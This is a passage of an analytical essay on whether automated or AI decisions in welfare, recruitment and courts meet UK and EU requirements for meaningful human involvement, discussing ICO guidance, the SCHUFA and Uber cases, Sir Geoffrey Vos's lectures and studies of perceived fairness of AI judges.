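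EPIC, an American privacy organisation, thinks the test leaves a "massive loophole", because a human could press a button while the software makes every meaningful choice. EPIC (2026) seems to overlook that, on the ICO's reading, pressing a button isn't meaningful involvement, so the decision would still be solely automated. In practice, though, the carer can't see whether an officer read his file or only clicked, and the agency keeps the record of what she did.

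### Rejected with a glance

In recruitment, human review can easily become a formality. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers that had volunteered to discuss their automated recruitment tools, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Most said the tools only supported decisions. The software scored applicants for "fit", and hiring managers were supposed to review the scores and choose whom to take forward.

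The ICO found that in practice many of these decisions were solely automated. When applications piled up, managers concentrated on the highest scorers and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the lowest. In one case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The green candidates therefore get a human decision, but the rejections of red candidates are automated even though the same manager clicks the button.

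The workload makes this unsurprising. In a hypothetical case, a manager who spent five minutes on each of 400 applications would need about 33 hours, while reading only the 20 green ones would take less than two.

These employers volunteered, so the findings can't show how common the problem is. If volunteers are more careful than other employers, the ICO may have seen better practices than is typical. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals in the UK automated rejections entirely. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. The recruitment findings are a reason to treat that figure with caution, since an employer might count a glance at a red score as a check.

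The ICO allows these employers either to review every candidate properly or to let the software decide and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. In the UK, therefore, human involvement mostly determines which duties an organisation has, and no longer whether it may automate the decision.

### The European Union's stricter rule

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR still works as a prohibition on solely automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions, which apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can give their point of view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. EU regulators have held since 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review".

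In its *SCHUFA* decision of December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau. Without this ruling, a bureau could argue that it only calculates a number, and a bank that its staff make the decision, which would leave nobody responsible for an automated decision. Similar reasoning could apply to an agency that buys a program's recommendations and has officers who nearly always sign them.

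In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, the authority treated the decisions as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed them first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report on Euronext, and it has appealed. If the authority's account is right, a gentler message to the drivers would not have made the deactivations lawful.

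The EU may still loosen Article 22. The European Commission proposed changes to it, but an early draft by the member states appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, so the present rule will apply for some time.

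Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can't do, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about eligibility for public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 concerns whether a person could step in, not whether one actually decided. The compromise described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* set 2 December 2027 as the date the rules start to apply to these uses, and according to Cornelißen the postponement has been in force since July 2026.

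### Rules on sensing feelings and explaining products

Another EU law, the AI Act, deals more directly with empathy. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators doubted that such systems were reliable, and worried about the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and pupils. In effect, they restricted attempts to automate cognitive empathy in places where people can't easily refuse it.

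The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An AI interviewer may not infer nervousness from an applicant's voice, but it can reassure an applicant who types that she is nervous. The ban also wouldn't protect the carer, because benefit claimants are neither employees nor pupils, although a system that inferred his emotions from his voice would count as high-risk.

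Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, covers financial services sold at a distance. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a product, customers have a right to reach a human before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. They don't have to show that software made a decision about them or that anything went wrong. They keep this right even if the chatbot explains a loan patiently and accurately, and the directive doesn't require the human to be kinder than the chatbot.

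### A warm AI caseworker

Suppose the carer lives in England and the agency replaces its letters with an AI caseworker that phones people. It lets him talk about his mother, says the past month sounds frightening, and asks why his form was late. He tells it about the sepsis and sends the discharge summary. The caseworker decides he had no good reason for the delay, because he could have filled in the form on his phone from his hospital bed. It explains this clearly, apologises for the bad news and tells him how to appeal.

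The AI caseworker made a decision because it weighed the applicant's reason and reached a conclusion, and refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The decision was solely automated because no human took part before the refusal. The engineers who built the caseworker don't count as human involvement, and a person who hears an appeal comes in too late.

None of the ICO's criteria concerns how anyone speaks to the claimant. The decision would count the same way if the caseworker had been rude or had sent one line of text. Making the AI kinder or better at explaining would not turn its decision into a human one. A second AI would not meet the requirement either, even if it had full authority to overrule the first and understood its weaknesses better than any officer, because the involvement has to be human.

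The caseworker's communication skills become useful only after the decision, when the safeguards apply. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the agency must tell the carer which factors led to the refusal and give him a chance to add information it missed. A good AI could do much of this, but it would meet the first duty by giving the specific reason about filling in the form from hospital, not by expressing sympathy.

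He must also be able to get a human to review the refusal. The reviewer needs the original facts, any new evidence he sends and the power to change the decision. If his appeal only reached another program, the agency would break the law. The agency has a month to act on his request, and can take two more if the case is complex. Article 22C doesn't require it to keep paying him during that time, and EPIC complains that the ICO underestimates what people lose while they wait.

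His hospital record raises a further problem, because under Article 22B an organisation generally may not make a significant decision by software alone if the decision relies even partly on health data. The exceptions are the person's explicit consent, or a strong public-interest ground together with a law or contract that calls for the decision. A welfare agency may well have such a law. But people tell an empathic chatbot more, so it will probably collect health information more often than a form would, which can trigger the stricter rule, and its empathy does not help the agency meet that rule.

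### A curt officer

Suppose that software recommends stopping a carer's payments and passes the file to an officer who can overrule it. She knows that the program often makes errors with medical evidence, so she reads the discharge summary, checks the dates and writes, "Late form excused. Payments continue." She never speaks to the carer, who doesn't know she exists. Her involvement is still meaningful, and it would have been if she had weighed the same evidence and refused him just as curtly, though he might then have grounds to appeal.

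A colleague rings the carer, listens for half an hour and is close to tears by the end. But his manager has told him to always accept the program's recommendation, so he confirms the refusal without opening the file.

| | AI caseworker | Curt officer | Kind officer who only confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a human act before the decision takes effect? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can that human change the result? | No human takes part | Yes | No |
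| Does that human weigh the evidence? | No human takes part | Yes | No |
| Is the carer treated warmly? (not part of the test) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is there meaningful human involvement? | No | Yes | No |

The test therefore seems intended to keep decisions under human control. It protects people from decisions that nobody with the power to change them has considered, and helps ensure that someone can answer for the result. If legislators had wanted to guarantee human contact, they would presumably have required a conversation, so an officer who never spoke to the carer would fail the test.

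A defender of dignity could argue that being considered by a person has value even without any contact. Some of Rubin's participants chose to wait for a human to read their story even though they would get no reply. The ICO cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. But the survey doesn't show whether they want a person to consider them or only want fewer mistakes. The UK's new articles fit the second aim better, since an agency can now let software refuse thousands of people and provide a human only for those who object.

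Even if the aim is control, a kind manner can help by bringing out facts missing from the file. An agency could use the AI caseworker to draw out people's circumstances and leave the decision to the curt officer. That arrangement would pass the test if she had time to read the evidence herself. If she saw only the caseworker's summary of the call, the software would already have determined which facts she could consider.

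## Can an AI meet the right to a human judge?

If the officer refuses him too, the carer can appeal to a tribunal, where a judge decides whether he had a good reason for sending the form late. Data-protection law lets the agency's software turn him down as long as a person can reconsider the refusal. Replacing the judge with software would be a bigger step, because nobody could reconsider the decision once his appeals ran out.

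The best-documented official view of that step comes from Sir Geoffrey Vos, who until October 2026 was Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. His reasons changed over time. In 2025 he argued partly from empathy, but he didn't mention it in his main lectures of 2026.

### What Article 6 guarantees

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It covers criminal charges and disputes about civil rights, and British courts apply it under the Human Rights Act 1998. The article doesn't use the word "human", but its drafters finished their work in 1950 and had only human tribunals in mind.

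The European Court of Human Rights assesses a tribunal's independence largely by how its members are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure, not by how kind they are. For an AI, the equivalent questions would be who trains the model, who can change it and who pays the developer. A government that could retrain an AI judge after an unwelcome ruling would have more control than one that could only dismiss a human judge.

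In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, a lecture given at Durham in May 2025, Vos (2025) argued that a machine can mimic independence but can't have it, because its training dictates its responses. He conceded that upbringing and education shape human judges too, but thought people have always understood "independent and impartial" to allow for that. The crucial difference, he said, is that machines can't have human emotions or empathy, show mercy or sympathy, or "laugh or cry." He therefore doubted that an AI could be an Article 6 tribunal, though he could see both sides.

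Vos's step from empathy to impartiality is hard to follow. A cold judge who never laughs or cries doesn't breach Article 6. Sympathy can even threaten impartiality, as it may have done among the federal judges whose rulings in the simulated war crimes appeal depended on how likeable the defendant was. Vos's argument is more convincing as a claim that people want someone like themselves to judge them. But that wish, much like role-reversibility, concerns who the judge is and what she shares with the defendant, so an AI's kind manner would not satisfy it.

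Vos noticed that if a machine can't be an independent and impartial tribunal, a human judge who relies on a machine's advice may also breach Article 6. He thought the article might then need softening to allow such help.

Vos (2026) relied less on Article 6 in an August 2026 lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*. He repeated his doubt and acknowledged that some lawyers disagree. He argued that, either way, the right to a human decision in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases is "deeply entrenched in our constitutional settlement", and only legislation could change it. In the terms used for licensing laws, this is an identity rule, although Vos bases it on the constitution as a whole and not on one provision. Parliament could repeal it, but if Vos is also right about Article 6, an Act that imposed AI judges on unwilling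 litigants would put the UK in breach of the Convention.

### From empathy to consent

In a lecture at Oxford in November 2024, Vos said that the public would never let machines settle personal matters that call for human emotion or empathy. At Durham six months later, he called that "perhaps too unequivocal". Others had persuaded him that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about child custody or the end of a life. He recalled a school debate in which most people thought the public would never put up with speed cameras.

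In an October speech, *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) gave a conference of legal technologists three reasons against AI judges. First, judicial decisions are everyone's last resort, so a wrong one usually stands. Second, machines will arguably never fully mimic a human's "emotion, idiosyncracy, empathy and insight". Third, an AI's decision reflects the state of knowledge at one moment, so the law might stop developing, especially if people lost the ability to check the AI's decisions.

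Empathy then dropped out. In February 2026, Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, argued that human judges must be central to final decisions because they are the last resort, and because citizens won't accept a system that machines run entirely. In Edinburgh that April, Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, listed five reasons why humans will remain important to justice:

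- People need human judges to make final appeal decisions about their basic rights.
- People need to develop the law as society changes.
- Machines decide in seconds, but people take much longer to understand and accept a decision, and need other people's help to do so.
- Justice depends on public confidence as well as on correct results.
- People need lawyers to explain a complicated world.

Helping someone accept a bad result surely takes some empathy, but Vos didn't use the word. In Sydney he mainly demanded that no court impose a machine's decision without the parties' "fully informed consent".

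This was a change of emphasis rather than a retraction, since Vos had already called judges the last resort in 2025 and was speaking to different audiences. But it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to keep human judges for their empathy. In October 2025 he doubted that machines could *mimic* empathy, which is a doubt about displayed empathy, and readers already rate chatbots' written replies as more empathic than clinicians'. If courts keep human judges because machines sound unfeeling, the case for human judges weakens whenever machines' wording improves. An argument from consent doesn't have this weakness, because a litigant who asks for a human judge and gets a machine still hasn't got what he asked for, however considerate the machine is.

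The other two reasons, last resort and public confidence, are less secure than consent. If nobody can correct a wrong final decision, we should want the most accurate judge available, and Vos expects machines to become at least as reliable as people in many areas. So the last-resort argument supports human judges only if we also accept his claim that people have a fundamental right to have other people settle their cases. Public confidence can change, and Vos expects it to. He told his Edinburgh audience that young people don't share older lawyers' hostility to machine-made decisions.

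Confidence is also the reason for requiring a human judge that displayed empathy could affect most. People who found an AI judge patient and kind might trust it more, whether or not it decided well. They might also agree more readily to let it decide their cases, so a court that relied on consent would have to make sure litigants knew how often the system was wrong.

### An arbitrator that people choose

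Outside the courts, machines can already do some of this work if the parties consent. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by the decision of someone they have chosen. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes of limited value in which only documents are submitted. *AI in Arbitration* (Vos, 2026) reports that the AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then reviews its reasoning and the decision.

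Vos sees no reason in principle to stop parties from choosing a machine to settle their dispute, since they can already choose the law that governs their contract and the place where they will settle disputes. He points out that eBay resolves 60 million disputes a year, about 90% of them reportedly without human intervention. He expects that parties will eventually agree to arbitration by AI alone in some cases because it costs less. The losing party might still ask a court not to enforce the award, arguing that it conflicts with public policy.

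Displayed empathy plays almost no part in the association's scheme. Two building firms that disagree about an invoice submit their papers, and there is no oral hearing. Such disputes are a sensible place to start, because the firms probably care more about money and speed than about whether anyone listened to them.

Agreement is less meaningful when one side writes the contract. In one experiment described below, a seller's terms require a man who buys a faulty camera to go to arbitration. Most buyers never read such terms. If the clause named an AI arbitrator, the man would have consented in law, but hardly with his "eyes open", the standard Vos set for courts in Edinburgh. The carer could face the same problem if his agency added such a clause to its application form.

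The AI arbitrator also raises the question of whether a human reviewer really decides the case. Vos thinks the hardest problem in the area is separating decisions that machines make from decisions they only assist. Software that researches the law for a judge can also recommend who should win. Vos predicts that if a judge is asked to approve 1,000 of a machine's recommendations, pressure of time and money will lead her to approve them.

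### Do people think an AI judge is less fair?

Vos could only guess at public confidence, but researchers have measured part of it. In the first study in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), run in September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one of three stories in which a man called John Smith loses his case. In the first, an arbitrator denies him a refund for a camera. In the second, a court refuses him bail on a drugs charge. In the third, he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller dies of a heart attack during his robbery.

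Some participants read that a human had made the decision, and others that an algorithm had. The researchers described both decision-makers as highly accurate, and also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could trace how the decision-maker reached the result. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions.

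On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.466 points less fair than the human's. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 and a traceable method by 0.305. The gap was smallest for the camera (0.35), larger for bail (0.41) and largest for the prison sentence (0.56). This order fits Vos's view that people will trust machines more with minor disputes, but the differences between the cases could be due to chance.

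In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail case with 5,086 people, and those who read the human version gave ratings 0.578 points higher on average than those who read the algorithm version. The reported standard error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the gap was about 0.33 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the human version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version about 59% of the time. An AI label had an effect of almost the same size on rated empathy in Rubin's first study (0.34).

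The average ratings in the second study, which follow from the researchers' estimates, show what the improvements did for each decision-maker.

| Bail decision | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Method that is hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Method that anyone can trace | 4.94 | 4.32 |

A hearing helped the algorithm, but it helped the human judge at least as much, so the gap didn't narrow when both offered one. An algorithm that heard John still scored below a judge who didn't. It would take both improvements, whose average effects add up to 0.582, to roughly close the gap, and then only against a judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It may be realistic, because a court could afford to give everyone a hearing before a machine, while many people now get no hearing at all. The carer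 might reasonably prefer half an hour with a patient AI to a human judge who only read his file.

The researchers also looked into why people thought the human was fairer. They had asked people how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether he would feel he had been able to make his case. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap in perceived fairness than beliefs about whether John was understood or felt able to make his case. This analysis was exploratory, but it counts against the idea that people object to AI judges mainly because they lack empathy. If it is right, evidence that an AI judge makes few mistakes would improve its reputation more than a gentler manner would.

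Every decision about John went against him, which makes the test demanding, since courts most need the confidence of people who lose. But the participants only read about him, and in 2020 few could have imagined an algorithm that held a conversation. People who have since used chatbots might answer differently.

Later studies agree with the main finding. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), people rated AI judges as less fair both in their procedures and in how they treated those involved, the part of fairness closest to empathy. *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap* (Henning and Langenbach) tested the effect of giving reasons for three kinds of public decision, with 4,250 participants. Reasons made decisions seem fairer whether a person or a machine had decided. So reasons, like a hearing, are worth having from an AI, but they don't give it an advantage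 over a person who also offers them.

Adding a human reviewer can reduce the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. In two experiments with 7,651 people, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, compared a human, an algorithm, and a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. The third arrangement closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. It worked even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

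This is a problem for any court that relies on public confidence as a safeguard. Data-protection law distinguishes real review from cursory approval, but these participants largely didn't. If Vos's overworked judge approved 1,000 recommendations without reading them, the public might be as satisfied as if she had decided each case herself.

### Does a judgment need a human author?

The American law professor Eugene Volokh would not require a human judge. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues that if software could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, and was safe from hackers, we should in principle accept it as a judge. He thinks an opinion should be judged by whether it persuades, regardless of its source. He adds, in a passage Chen and colleagues quote, that the question about AI judges is "only whether they are at least as fair as human judges".

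The comparison with real judges is reasonable, since we don't expect human judges to be perfect. Persuasion is a less reliable test. At Durham, Vos mentioned experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for opposite results. If an AI can write a persuasive opinion for either side, readers' approval can't show that it picked the right one. Volokh could have the evaluators compare opinions on both sides of the same case, which would help where one side has the better argument. It would help less in sentencing, or in deciding what counts as a good reason for a late form, where a fair judge could decide either way.

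A test of written opinions also leaves out the hearing. Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes defend "responsive judging", in which a judge must respond to people's emotions as well as their arguments. A responsive judge notices that a man representing himself has stopped following, explains the point again, and realises that his anger at the agency is really fear about his mother. Displayed empathy matters more on this view than on any other in the debate, and an AI could probably do some of what a responsive judge does. It could explain things patiently at any hour and ask about the hospital stay that the carer forgot to mention.

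Responding to emotion also means letting it affect the outcome when it should, as with a plea for mercy at sentencing, and ignoring it when it shouldn't. An AI that soothed everyone but made the same decisions it would have made anyway would respond to emotion only in its manner. GPT-4o came close to this when it treated sympathetic facts as irrelevant even after Posner and Saran told it to consider them, although newer models may respond differently to such instructions.

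Chen and colleagues describe a related view from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who defined adjudication as a process in which the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. On this view, if a machine can't respond to reasons, an AI judge is a contradiction in terms. That was a powerful objection to the statistical tools of 2022, but it is weaker against language models, which can address an argument and sometimes change their answer because of it. They may also change their answer because the user sounds certain.

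Other theorists hold that law needs a human author, however good an AI's text is. A judgment is an order from a public authority, and in countries such as England and the United States it also becomes a rule for later cases. These theorists argue that a community governs itself only if its members make those rules, and that nobody has made a rule that a model generated. Vos's worry that AI would stop the law from developing is a practical version of this argument.

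The argument is strongest for appeal courts, which settle what the law means for everyone. It is much weaker for a judge who works out the damages for a broken wrist from a table of earlier awards. Vos asks why an injured person should wait two years for a result that an AI could produce in two minutes, and a theory about the authorship of law gives that person little reason to wait.

### What courts allow judges to do with AI

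In July 2025 judges, academics, lawyers and technologists met in London to discuss whether AI can, or should, be trained for judicial empathy. According to Whittaker, in *Law, Ethics and AI*, they agreed that AI can't genuinely experience empathy, though it may become better at recognising and responding to a person's circumstances. They wanted human judges to keep moral understanding, compassion, discretion and decisions about witnesses' credibility. But they concluded that people's acceptance of AI in the justice system will depend on trust, not empathy. Vos's speeches moved in the same direction over the following year.

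The official rules in England and Wales also apply regardless of what an AI feels. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows AI to support judges' decisions but not to replace them. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, and pilots have included summarising documents, building chronologies and rewriting text in accessible language.

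Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that Sir Colin Birss, who issued the statement and succeeded Vos as Master of the Rolls in November, requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output. So a judge could use software to put her reasons to the carer more kindly, provided that she had reached the decision herself and checked the wording. An AI's displayed empathy is therefore acceptable for explaining a judgment but doesn't count toward reaching one.

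Courts in several other countries have adopted similar principles:

- In Canada, the national council of judges has issued guidelines under which AI can't supplant judges' exclusive responsibility for decisions, according to Torys' *AI will not be judging you*.
- The Philippine Supreme Court adopted a framework in February 2026 under which technology should not replace judicial decision-making, according to Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026).
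- Australia has no uniform approach, because each court and tribunal makes its own rules, as the country's Administrative Review Tribunal explains.

Judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already use AI extensively to inform their decisions, according to Vos, and Chinese judges routinely use it in sentencing. These courts too keep a human in the loop, at least formally. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare courts in China with those in the United States, the UK and Australia, and argue that shared terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" mean very different things. The same may well be true of "human oversight". It could describe a judge who reaches her own view before looking at the AI's, or one who must justify departing from the AI's view.

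If the protection lies in the judge's review, the judge must be able to disagree with the machine. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, predicted in November 2026 that AI may leave a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges to supervise it. According to Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, he wants future lawyers to train without AI so that they can supervise it. Training without AI would help with Vos's fear that people will lose the ability to check machines' decisions. But it wouldn't give the cadre more time, and a smaller group of judges would presumably have more decisions each to check.
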